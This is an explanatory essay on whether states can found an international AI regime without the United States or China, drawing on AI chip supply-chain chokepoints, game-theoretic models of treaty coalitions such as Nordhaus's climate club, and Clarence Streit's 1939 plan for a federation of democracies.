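# Founding an international AI regime without all the major powers

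## What does it mean to found an AI regime without a major power?

An international regime is a standing set of rules, and often a body to run them, that states agree on for one subject. Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, 42 states coordinate their export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Artificial intelligence has no regime of comparable reach. Natorski (2025) recounts in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a United Nations advisory body found hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles in 2024, but no global framework that was both comprehensive and representative. One obstacle is that the United States and China, the two states that matter most, may not both want a regime. States that do want one can wait for them or begin without either or both. What a partial regime can achieve depends on which states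 are missing and what its founders set it up to do.

The founding members are the states that belong to a regime when it starts to operate and that write its first rules; the United Nations had 51 of them in 1945. A major power is a state that can defeat a regime's purpose by staying out. A cap on the world's nuclear arsenals in 1970 would have achieved little without the Soviet Union. A holdout is a state that was invited but has not joined, as was the case with the United States and the League of Nations. An excluded power is a state that the founders chose not to invite or that they aimed the regime against. The Soviet Union was the excluded power of CoCom, the group through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist states during the Cold War.

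Founders also decide how other states can join. Any state may join an open coalition on equal terms by accepting its rules, as any state can ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a closed coalition, the members decide who may join. NATO, for example, admits a new ally only when every existing one agrees. This difference matters more than the number of members. Natorski uses the political scientist John Ruggie's definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate their relations by general principles that define proper conduct for a class of actions. A small group can meet this definition, but a closed group of any size can lack the inclusiveness and equal treatment that distinguish multilateral practice from "coalitions of the willing".

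### Refusal, exclusion and rival bodies

If a major power refuses to join, the founders can still try to bring it in by softening the terms, offering money or waiting for a change of government. But they risk weakening the rules to suit a state that then stays out anyway. Woodrow Wilson did much to shape the League of Nations' covenant, and the US Senate still rejected it.

Founders who don't invite a major power at the start avoid that problem. They can write strict rules quickly because they don't need to please the absent state. But if they invite that state later, they are asking it to accept rules that others wrote without it, and perhaps wrote with it in mind as the threat.

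A power that founds a rival body is harder to win over than one that only stays out, because it has its own members and rules to defend. Third states also come under pressure to choose between the two bodies. Rival groups already exist in AI. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, and the United States leads a supply-chain group called Pax Silica.

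In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a major power refused to join or was unwelcome. Suppose a coalition admits any state that opens its data centres to foreign inspectors, and the founders know that China or the United States will never do so. That power is formally free to join but effectively excluded, so the terms of entry show more about whether it was welcome than the wording of the invitation does.

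### What the founders want the regime to do

Natorski cites a survey in which Maas and Villalobos sorted 47 proposals for AI institutions under seven functions, including building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions, and sharing benefits. Separating four jobs is enough to work out who has to belong to an institution: binding members, denying inputs to outsiders, building something jointly, and setting norms.

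Of a regime's jobs, binding its members suffers most when a major power is missing, at least where the danger is global. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an agreement to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. MIRI concedes that one reckless project outside the agreement could undo the benefit of every member's caution. Partial adoption could even increase the danger, since careful states would slow down while careless ones carried on. Researchers could move abroad, and members could hide forbidden work in laboratories outside, a form of leakage (the movement of a restricted activity from members to non-members). Outsiders would also be free riding, or benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. Other binding rules work better without a major power. For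 example, a promise to test AI systems before hospitals use them protects patients in the states that keep it, whoever else signs.

A regime for denying inputs excludes its target by design, so its success depends on which suppliers join. Members that control every source of an essential machine can cut off a far larger state, but if one supplier stays out, the others may lose their customers to it. Economic size counts for little here, and the Netherlands matters more than many larger economies.

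States that want to build something together, such as a shared computing centre or a common model, can go ahead without a major power and keep the product for members, but they lose that power's money, chips and researchers, which makes scale difficult to achieve. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) calls on Europe, Japan, South Korea and other middle powers (states with real economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI) to pool large training runs, testing and energy investment. Five American companies expect to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI, while the European Union's programme of "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, aims for about €30 billion of public and private money. A joint project may also still need the absent power's permission. Japan's industrial AI project, Noetra, for example,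 plans to use some 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American export law.

Norms can spread beyond the states that adopt them because firms elsewhere want to sell to those states. Brookings notes that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. A norm can therefore start with a modest number of states. But a norm for the most capable models has very little effect if the companies that develop those models and their governments ignore it.

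Founders can design a regime to restrict outsiders as well as its own members. MIRI's proposal combines a halt among members with export controls on everyone else, so that outsiders lack the chips to do what members have given up. The controls work only against states that don't have an adequate chip supply of their own.

### Why the United States and China are the major powers

Frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, comes overwhelmingly from the United States and China. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, lists 59 notable American models in 2025 and 35 Chinese ones. South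 Korea produced eight, according to its science ministry. The gap in private investment is wider. Brookings cites nearly $286 billion in the United States in 2025 and a reported $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure omits much state-directed funding.

China counts as a major power alongside the United States, even though it has less computing capacity than all the other countries combined, which have about 18% of the total. That 18% is spread across many states, none of which produces models at China's rate. China also leads the United States in AI publications, citations and patent grants, by Stanford HAI's count, and Chinese companies release models close to the frontier for anyone to download. Because China has its own chip industry, though a much weaker one, its developers could keep training models after everyone else had agreed to stop. American developers could do the same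 with far more hardware. Taiwan or the Netherlands could wreck an export ban by refusing to take part, but neither could build frontier AI alone.

### Who controls the supply of AI chips

AI chips are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Their supply chain has several chokepoints, which are stages controlled by so few firms or states that those few can cut others off.

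Chipmaking begins with design, which American companies dominate. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia accounts for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and more than 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon and AMD, all American, account for most of the rest. Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative.

Most of these companies send their designs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes the chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, so Taiwan holds this chokepoint, though the United States is acquiring a share. TSMC's first Arizona plant is in mass production, and the second is due to start in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking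 push* (2026). TSMC has pledged a total of $265 billion to American projects, though AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* notes that it has no timeline for spending the money.

TSMC depends in turn on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which it cannot make itself. They use light to pattern features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds them. ASML has produced 340 and told American officials that it knows where each one is, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* (July 2026). The company insists that none is in China. The American commerce secretary suspects otherwise but has published no evidence.

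The Dutch government controls exports of these machines, but the United States has kept them out of China since 2019 and wants further restrictions. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their rules on an older type of lithography machine with American ones. If they did not, the United States would enforce its own rules on their companies through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to some equipment that foreign firms make with American technology. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported in November that the Dutch government had formally rejected the bill. The Dutch have money as well as sovereignty at stake, since ASML earned about a third of its 2025 revenue in China.

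High-bandwidth memory, which stores data and feeds it to the processor at high speed, is the most expensive component of an AI chip. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make most of it. Equally recent market shares for this memory alone were not available, but shares of the wider DRAM market, which includes it, give a rough idea. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38% of DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21% and China's CXMT 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

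South Korea thus holds most of this chokepoint, but it has not been free to decide how to use it. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), new American controls then effectively closed the Chinese market.

In the last step, TSMC joins processor and memory in a single package. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's capacity for this advanced packaging and more than 90% of high-bandwidth memory by value. Even without an export ban, other buyers would have found little left.

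China is building its own chip supply chain because American controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But China does hold a chokepoint further upstream in rare earths, which are metals used in ASML's machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls* (2025), Beijing announced in October 2025 that it would require licences even for foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths make up more than 0.1% of the value. A coalition that cuts China off from one input has to expect China to restrict another in return.

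This distribution of control heavily favours Washington. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea can withhold advanced chips from China. A coalition without the United States would have chip fabrication, lithography and most memory production, but American export rules already apply to all three. Brookings warns that even a cautious middle-power effort could provoke Washington to restrict access to processors and cloud services or use security ties as pressure.

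### Recruitment or rivalry

Supporters of starting early expect a partial regime to draw outsiders in. In MIRI's account, members would offer newcomers access to shared computing clusters, and poorer states would get technical help. States that stayed out would face non-party measures, meaning trade bans, denied supplies or other penalties imposed by members. The pressure to join would grow as outsiders' chips wore out and became obsolete. Joining would also get cheaper, since the founders would already have paid for much of the monitoring.

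This argument rests on how the regime is designed, and it doesn't cover the case where a major power stays out. MIRI envisions both the United States and China joining early, and it relies on other countries' dependence on trade with those two. The same inducements might not work on the United States or China themselves.

The opposite expectation is that a partial regime will become a tool of one side. The strongest founder would shape the rules to suit itself, while the absent power would develop substitutes and gather its own partners. Brookings sees a hint of this in a draft State Department letter, possibly never sent, that treats Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The Dutch government similarly fears that the MATCH Act could speed up China's efforts to make its own chips.

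The same pressure that brings a small chip importer into a regime may push a major power towards self-sufficiency. Growing membership is therefore weak evidence by itself that the regime can draw in a missing major power. A harder test is whether that power eventually joined because of something the members did.

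## When can a small group of states cooperate while others stay out?

Free riding threatens any regime whose benefits reach outsiders, because a state can want the regime to succeed and still refuse to join. Most of the theory about how groups hold together despite free riding comes from work on environmental treaties, whose members pay to protect air or water that everyone shares.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, analysed situations in which each participant does better by refusing restraint, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all accepted it. He used k for the smallest number of participants who, by restraining themselves alone, end up better off than if nobody did. A group of that size may resent its free riders but still gains from its agreement, while a smaller group loses.

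The number of outsiders a group can tolerate depends on the problem. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to split the cost, however many others use its light. Limits on whaling, however, fail if enough ships keep hunting freely. Schelling's harbour example shows how sharply the tolerable number can change. More than 40 ships clog the harbour, so owners agree to run their ships only a third of the time. If 90 of 100 owners join, they have 30 ships out at once, and the ten outsiders bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, a single outsider pushes the total above 40. A shared AI computing centre resembles the lighthouse, while a halt on dangerous AI development is closer to the whaling limits or the harbour.

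### Ten states and one agreement

Suppose ten identical states can each restrain some harmful activity. A state that does so gives up 3.5 units of benefit, and each of the ten, including that state, gains 1. A state that acts alone has a net loss of 2.5, although the ten together have a net gain of 6.5.

| Members | Net gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
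| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | none outside | 65 |

A group of four is the smallest that profits, and it is also stable. If one member left, the other three would each lose 0.5 and give up, so the state that left would get nothing instead of 0.5. No outsider wants to join, because it already gets 4 and would net only 1.5 as the fifth member. A group of five is unstable for the same reason. Any member can leave and get 4 instead of 1.5, because the other four would still profit and carry on.

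An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett reasoned that a treaty has to be self-enforcing because nobody can force a country to join and members can withdraw. In both of his models, such agreements add little when many countries share the resource. In the ten-state example, the stable group produces 26 of a possible 65.

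Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, used a linear game like the ten-state example and found that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. The limit depends on the problem and ranges from fewer than three countries to at least 200.

The groups shrink further when states choose how much to do as well as whether to take part. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) found that if identical countries face rising costs as they cut emissions more deeply, stable groups have only two or three members. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price (the charge on each ton of carbon dioxide) would reach a fifth of the efficient level. Nordhaus also showed that a country suffering a tenth of the world's climate damage has reason to set its own carbon price at a tenth of the global damage per ton, even without a treaty. A large state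 therefore has more reason than a small one to restrain itself, but an agreement also loses more when a large state stays out.

Schelling asked what the outsiders might do once a first group has committed itself. In the ten-state example, four of the six outsiders could raise their payoffs from 4 to 4.5 each by forming a second group. A separate body can therefore be useful where contributions add up. But if the first group is too large, the outsiders have no reason to organise. When seven states commit themselves permanently, the other three get 7 each, and they would get only 6.5 each if they all joined together. Founders who promise restraint unconditionally give up some of their power to recruit.

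Leakage is worse than free riding alone because outsiders do more of the restricted activity, rather than the same amount as before. It can happen even if no factory or laboratory moves, because when members stop buying an input, it gets cheaper for everyone else. If leakage cancelled a fifth of each contribution, each member of a group of four would receive 3.2 for a cost of 3.5, and the smallest profitable group would rise to five.

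### Agreements that wait for enough members

Schelling concluded that problems of this type need coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision or some way to make each participant's choice conditional on the others'. Treaty drafters can do the last of these with a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty binds nobody until there is enough participation for it to enter into force. The threshold may be based on the number of members or on something such as their combined emissions or computing capacity.

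In the ten-state example, a threshold of four protects the founders because none of them has to contribute until the group has enough members to gain from cooperating. A threshold of ten seems to eliminate free riding. Each state knows that it will gain 6.5 if all ten sign and that its refusal would leave everyone with nothing, so all ten should sign.

However, states may not believe the clause. Suppose nine states have signed and the tenth refuses. The nine can honour the threshold and get nothing, or drop it and get 5.5 each. If the tenth expects them to drop it, it will stay out and get 9 without contributing.

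A high threshold also gives bargaining power to any state whose ratification the treaty needs. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could take effect only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Once the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which held out until 2004. Founders who want to begin without a major power have to set a threshold they can reach without it.

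### The climate club

Penalties on outsiders can hold a larger group together. In the ten-state example, a member of any group larger than four gains 2.5 by leaving. A penalty of 2.5 on every outsider cancels that gain, so a group of any size up to ten can stay together. With a slightly higher penalty, outsiders do better by joining, and the group grows until all ten belong.

Nordhaus proposed a climate club on this principle. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. To test the idea, Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and simulated 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0% to 10%. A region joined if membership raised its own income, after counting the cost of cutting emissions, the climate damage avoided and the effects on trade. A club counted as stable only if no set of regions could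 do better by joining or leaving together, which is a stricter test than checking single departures.

| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if all join | Result with tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All or most regions join at very low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | Full participation at tariffs of about 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | More than 90% of the possible gains at 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Full participation never reached, even at 10% |

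In Nordhaus's climate simulations, no region joined the coalition at any carbon price without a tariff on non-members. He also tried starting with a coalition of the industrial countries that had taken on binding targets at Kyoto, and without penalties it collapsed every time.

The American figures show how the tariff changes the incentive to join. With a $25 carbon price, no tariff and all other rich countries in the club, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion. The United States would lose $15.6 billion through trade as an outsider, but as a member it would gain $36.7 billion by taxing imports from the countries still outside. More than two-thirds of the change comes from taxing these imports, and that income would disappear as the remaining outsiders joined.

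The $100 club fails because a higher target price makes membership more expensive without making exclusion more expensive. If global climate damage is $25 a ton, a country that bears a tenth of it would charge $2.50 on its own and would have to raise that to $25 to join. At $100 a ton, it would have to go from $10 to $100, while the tariff would hurt it no more than before. The penalty also weakens as regions drop out, because fewer countries impose it. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price ends up lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one. An AI club would face the same problem if it asked members to give up advanced models altogether and threatened outsiders with only a modest loss of trade.

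In the simulations that included a tariff, the United States joined 70% of the time, China 63% and the European Union 83%. These results support the claim that outside pressure can get large economies to join when the demands are moderate. They are weaker evidence about a real confrontation, because Nordhaus assumed that governments pursue only national income and that nobody retaliates.

### Who pays for the penalty?

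Many penalties hurt the states that impose them. Members of a climate treaty could punish a deserter by polluting more, but they would suffer from the extra pollution too. The equivalent for AI would be to respond to a state that races by racing too. Nordhaus argued for a penalty unrelated to the original problem, such as a tariff, because members can impose it without giving up their own restraint.

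A small group may lose more from imposing even an outside penalty than it gains from cooperating. Suppose that, in the ten-state example, each member loses 0.1 for every outsider the group punishes. Four members facing six outsiders would lose 0.6 each, more than the 0.5 they each gain from cooperating. Nine members facing one outsider would lose only 0.1 each, out of a gain of 5.5. The threat is therefore weakest when few states have joined, which is when the founders need it most, and outsiders may ignore it. A larger group can threaten more credibly, but the founders must first attract enough members.

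A large importer can gain at an outsider's expense by charging a small tariff, which pushes foreign sellers to lower their prices. Denying exports doesn't have that advantage because the seller loses the sale, as ASML would in China.

The penalty also has to affect enough of the outsider's economy. Nordhaus found that taxing only the carbon content of imports, the approach behind the European Union's border charge, would do little to get countries to join the club. For example, less than 1% of American electricity is exported, so such a tax would cover very little of American coal plants' emissions. A uniform tariff covers everything the outsider sells to members, but it conflicts with existing trade law. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend that law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation.

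A major power has little reason to accept such an amendment. Small exporters may have to absorb a tariff, but China can retaliate by withholding rare earths, and the United States by restricting chips, software or military support. Members then have to weigh the harm from retaliation against the value of the outsider's membership. They may still go ahead if the danger is great, but they can no longer use Nordhaus's low tariffs to judge how much they would lose.

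### When one outsider can undo everyone's restraint

In the ten-state example, every contribution helps, regardless of who else takes part. Now suppose that each state that restrains itself still loses 3.5, but no state benefits unless all ten join, in which case each receives 10. This is a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful state determines the result for everyone. No state can gain by free riding, because leaving would end its own benefit along with everyone else's, so an agreement among all ten needs no penalties. But if only nine join, each loses 3.5 and gains nothing, so a state that doubts any of the others has good reason to stay out too.

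Schelling distinguished problems that need enforcement from those in which people are stuck at the worse of two stable outcomes. In a weakest-link problem, states that agree on the danger mostly need confidence in one another, which inspections or a high entry threshold could provide. That confidence won't help if a major power thinks the danger is small or expects an enormous gain from carrying on. The members then have to change that power's beliefs or incentives, and their own restraint achieves nothing until they do.

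Problems with a tipping point fall between the two extremes. Nordhaus's simulations treated each extra ton of carbon as equally harmful. Nordhaus noted that if emissions above some level caused unlimited damage, many different combinations of cuts could keep the world below that level. An agreement might then survive the departure of one country but not of several. The simulations don't show how a club would behave if there were such a tipping point.

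AI risk could fit either pattern, depending on its size. Suppose six projects each have an independent 5% chance of causing disaster. The combined risk is 26.5% (1 − 0.95⁶), and it falls to 5% if five stop. The first project to stop removes about 4 percentage points and the last removes 5, so a halt by most of the projects removes most of the risk. If each project's chance is 90%, disaster is almost certain with six projects and still 90% likely with one, so nearly all the benefit comes from stopping the last project.

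Both calculations assume that the last project behaves as it did before. If it speeds up and its risk rises from 5% to 30%, the total risk is higher after the partial halt than the 26.5% from all six projects. The project might speed up because it can hire the researchers the others let go, or because it sees a chance to win outright. It might also slow down, if it was racing because it feared the other five. The case for starting without a major power therefore depends partly on why that power is racing, and on whether the members can prevent it from getting the freed researchers and chips.

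### Founding small and admitting others later

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that a few committed states can set deep rules, meaning rules that demand large changes from what states would have done anyway, and admit others over time. A conference of all states tends to settle for shallower rules. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) quotes an earlier study by Downs and others on an anti-pollution plan for the Mediterranean, whose negotiators won consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping.

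The order in which states join can affect how strict a regime is. For example, five states might want to cut a harmful activity by 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If they all negotiate together and the state in the middle decides, they agree on 30%. If the three states that want the largest cuts start alone, they agree on 40%, the preference of the middle state among them. The other two may later accept 40% because membership brings them trade or technology. If changing the rule takes three-quarters of the votes, the three states that would prefer a weaker rule can't undo it. Under simple majority voting, they would lower it to 30%.

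Starting with a small group leads to deep cooperation only if the early rules are hard to change, and states that join later may object to that rigidity. Britain joined the European Community in 1973, three years after the six founders had settled how to finance it. The arrangement suited France's farmers far better than British taxpayers, and Britain fought over its contribution until it won a permanent rebate in 1984, but the founders kept most of their system. A major power outside an AI regime would be in a stronger position than Britain was to demand new rules before joining, because it could build a rival body.

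Lock-in can hurt the founders as well. They write their rules when they know least about the problem, and a threshold for amending them that prevents good rules from being weakened also makes mistakes hard to fix. A limit on computing power for AI might be obsolete within a few years, so founders may want to make the technical limits easy to revise and the basic commitments hard to weaken.

Some theory also favours starting with loose rules. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models agreements whose members cooperate only partly. In this model, a coalition that starts small can grow large over time, and broad, shallow, short-lived agreements leave everyone better off than narrow, deep, long-lasting ones. The model concerns a benefit that accumulates gradually, as in climate policy. Many small efforts are less useful if one uncontrolled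 AI project could cause the disaster the agreement is meant to prevent.

### Do stricter treaties attract fewer members?

Bernauer and colleagues tested the supposed trade-off between depth and breadth on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, counting how many countries had ratified each by 2006. They controlled for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open. Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30% fewer ratifications, as the theory predicts. Provisions for monitoring or enforcement made no significant difference, and procedures for settling disputes were associated with 29% more ratifications.

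Those results suggest that founders can add inspections without deterring states from joining, but the treaties may have been too weak to test this. Bernauer and colleagues could record only whether a treaty had enforcement provisions, and they acknowledge that most of these may exist in name only. States have little reason to stay out of a treaty because of a penalty they never expect to face. The data also leave out any treaty that negotiators abandoned because its terms were too strict.

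Money had the largest effect. Treaties that offered help to all members had 79% more ratifications, and those that offered it to developing countries had more than seven times as many as treaties without it. But Nordhaus warned that payments can destabilise a coalition. If three countries share a surplus of 300 equally and a majority can rewrite the deal, two of them can take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any new division can be overturned in the same way. The two findings are compatible if a treaty fixes its aid in advance and doesn't reopen the division at every meeting. However, the aid that persuades a poor country to sign won't persuade the United States or China.

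Trade restrictions seem to help treaties grow after they take effect. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examined 647 agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015 and found that those with more trade restrictions later gained more members and amendments. Restrictions can lead exporters shut out of members' markets to press their own governments to join. The correlation fits Nordhaus's theory but doesn't prove that the restrictions caused the growth. Researchers dispute how important restrictions were even for the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the best-known example.

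The number of members can also overstate what a treaty achieves. About 150 countries signed the climate and biodiversity conventions in 1992, and the UN's food and agriculture agency, FAO, asked whether such treaties achieve full cooperation or only record what states would have done without them. A count also gives a small island the same weight as the United States. When the members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of fish caught by non-members' ships, Belize, Honduras, Panama, Sierra Leone and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which all needed the members' markets far more than the members needed their fish, reformed their fisheries and joined.

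## Should a world federation have begun with the democracies alone?

Plans to start a regime with a few members and admit others later are older than the theory of environmental treaties. *Union Now*, by the American journalist Clarence Streit (1939), set out the best-known such plan for world government. Streit had spent almost a decade reporting on the League of Nations, whose members failed to stop Japan's conquest of Manchuria or Italy's of Ethiopia. He proposed a federation with fifteen democracies as its nucleus, which would admit other countries as they became democratic until it covered the world.

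The fifteen were the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Their common government would control citizenship, defence, trade, money and communications, so members would share an army and a currency and charge one another no tariffs. National governments would keep all other powers, whether they were monarchies or republics, capitalist or socialist.

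The League of Nations would continue alongside the federation. The founders would keep their votes and vetoes in the League and use it to deal with countries outside the federation. Streit expected the federation to absorb the League gradually as more countries joined.

Streit thought some sixty states could not agree on a real constitution, because each additional state was another that had to consent. He wanted between twelve and twenty founders and chose them partly to avoid arguments. Czechoslovakia and republican Spain had strong claims to be founders, but other democracies might have stayed away for fear of having to go to war for them immediately. Even Finland could wait if its border with the Soviet Union frightened the others.

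### Leagues and unions

Streit divided all organisations of states into leagues and unions. In a league, governments make the rules, usually with one vote each, and the rules bind governments. In a union, citizens elect the lawmakers and the laws bind citizens directly. If a member of a league builds forbidden weapons, the others can only punish the whole country, including the people who opposed the weapons, whereas a union can prosecute the officials responsible.

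Streit's model was the United States. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the thirteen states for money but had no way to make them pay. The Constitution that replaced the Articles in 1789 let the federal government tax and prosecute individuals. Streit thought an alliance of democracies would be even weaker than a league, because voters would resist being drawn automatically into other countries' wars.

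His union would have a lower house with one deputy for every million citizens, giving the United States 124 of the 277 seats. In the 40-seat senate, the United States would have eight seats, Britain and France four each, and every other founder two.

The founders had to be democracies because of this structure. A dictatorship can't send freely elected deputies to a common parliament, and Streit thought that people who believed the state existed for its citizens could not share a government with people who believed citizens existed for the state. The argument is much weaker for an ordinary treaty on one subject, because such a treaty binds governments, and a dictatorship can keep or break its rules just as a democracy can.

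### How strong were the fifteen?

Streit collected figures, mostly from League of Nations yearbooks, to show that the democracies were far stronger than they realised.

| Measure (1937 unless stated) | Fifteen democracies | Germany, Italy and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Population without colonies (1936) | 280 million | 189 million |
| Share of world trade | 65% | 18% |
| Share of known gold reserves | 90% | 3% |
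| Share of oil production | 66% | 0.3% |
| Share of steel production | 61% | 21% |
| Bank deposits | $98.7 billion | $14.1 billion |
| Naval tonnage, built and building | 3.6 million | 1.8 million |
| Military spending | $3.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Warplanes | 14,400 | 8,500 |
| Military spending, with December 1938 updates | $3.7 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Warplanes, with December 1938 updates | 12,800 | 17,700 |

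The founders fall behind in the last two rows. Streit printed the newer figures for the great powers in a note but did not add them up. The totals here combine them with his older figures for the other countries. German spending includes new factories and airfields, and Japanese spending includes the war in China. The democracies stayed well ahead at sea.

Streit replied that the democracies' potential strength mattered more, since they had the oil, steel and factories to outbuild any attacker. He was right about American industry in the long run. But in the spring of 1940 Germany overran five of the fifteen proposed founders (Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France) before that potential could help them. Defeating Germany also took the Soviet Union, which he had left out. He could still have answered that these countries fell because the democracies had never united.

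### Why outsiders might join

Streit expected the nucleus to grow as the United States had, by offering newcomers the same rights as the founders. Any democracy that guaranteed the union's bill of rights could apply, and it would need only a simple majority vote to join. The nucleus was therefore between an open coalition and a closed one, because the test was public but the members would decide who had passed.

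He did not want to penalise outsiders. The union would disarm to some extent, launch no crusade against dictatorships and trade with everyone. Its common market might still have worked somewhat like the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club. The fifteen sold 73% of their exports to one another and only 11% to Germany, Italy and Japan, each of which sold roughly half its exports to the fifteen. If the union had kept tariffs on outsiders, exporters in those three countries would have had a strong reason to want their countries to join.

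Most of all, Streit relied on the citizens of the dictatorships. He argued that once Germans, Italians and Japanese knew that overthrowing their rulers would make them equal members of the richest federation on earth, their rulers would have more to fear from them than from any foreign army. He thought a dictator who started a hopeless war to prevent a revolt would only arm the rebels.

The promise that might attract Germans would also threaten Hitler. Governments decide whether their countries join an international body, and a dictator could bring his country into this one only by giving up power. Streit wanted good relations with the Soviet Union and would have admitted it with its soviets and state ownership intact, but only after it guaranteed freedom of the press and allowed an opposition. Such terms effectively exclude a major power under one-party rule until its regime changes.

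Germany, Italy and Japan did later become close partners of the Western democracies. Stella (2022) counts this as partial vindication of Streit's ideas in *World Organization through Democracy*, a history published by a body that promotes them. The evidence is weak, since all three became democracies after military defeat and occupation, not because a union had drawn them in.

### Earlier plans and the Federal Union movement

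The idea of a democratic nucleus went back at least to the First World War. According to Stella, the American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote in 1917 that the war would be worth winning only if it led to a union of liberal peoples, which could become the cornerstone of a world federation. In 1919 the League to Enforce Peace, an American lobby for a world organisation, called for a league that would start from an "initiating nucleus" and could act without unanimity. The League of Nations instead included both democracies and autocracies and required unanimity for most important decisions.

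Three young men in Britain, Charles Kimber, Derek Rawnsley and Patrick Ransome, launched Federal Union in late 1938, shortly before Streit's book appeared. An American organisation of the same name followed in July 1939 to promote his plan. Time's *WAR AND PEACE* reported that the American group had 60 chapters, with 60 more forming, and that the British one had 250 chapters and 10,000 members.

The British group came to concentrate on a federation of Europe after the war. William Beveridge, who chaired its research institute, wanted the federation to include a democratic Germany. Streit would also have admitted a democratic Germany to his federation, but only after others had founded it.

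### Three objections

In a July 1939 review of Streit's plan, George Orwell objected that the union would leave six hundred million colonial subjects without a vote and give the British and French empires "fresh police forces", backed by American strength. In the review's opening, which History Today published as *Orwell Essay*, he argued that left-wing politics in a rich imperial country were "partly humbug", since few of their supporters would accept the fall in living standards that real change required.

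Streit's own population table supports the number. The fifteen democracies governed 914 million people, but only 280 million would have had a vote in the union. The other 634 million (69%) included almost everyone in India and the Black majority in South Africa, where Streit counted only white citizens.

Streit had anticipated the objection. He wrote that giving India representation by population would prevent the union from forming, which would help nobody. The colonies would get the union's other guarantees of individual rights and would train for full membership. He compared this to the American founders' decision to accept slavery in order to create a union that later abolished it.

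This comparison also weakens Streit's case. Abolition took more than seventy years and a civil war, and Streit set no date for the colonies. The founders would also have had a strong reason to delay, because at one deputy per million people, the 634 million would have sent 634 deputies to a house in which the founders had 277. India became independent without such a union in 1947, only eight years after the book. Orwell did not object to partial federations as such. In 1947 he argued for a socialist United States of Europe whose members would give up their colonies.

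Others suspected that the union was really an Anglo-American alliance. By Streit's figures, the United States, Britain and the five countries he grouped with Britain would have had about 200 million of the union's 280 million citizens and 22 of its 40 senate seats. Streit replied that deputies and senators elected as individuals would divide by party, as members of Congress from New York do, and that no nation could lose control of its language without its consent. He had rejected an English-speaking union because it would alarm the democracies it excluded and encourage other countries to unite against it.

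Two years later, in his 1941 sequel, he proposed one. Kirkus Reviews described the book as a programme for the immediate union of the English-speaking democracies, as a first step towards a world state. Germany had by then occupied five of the other founders, so the change had an obvious military reason. But it also made the suspicion much harder to answer, since he now wanted an Anglo-American union with the dominions.

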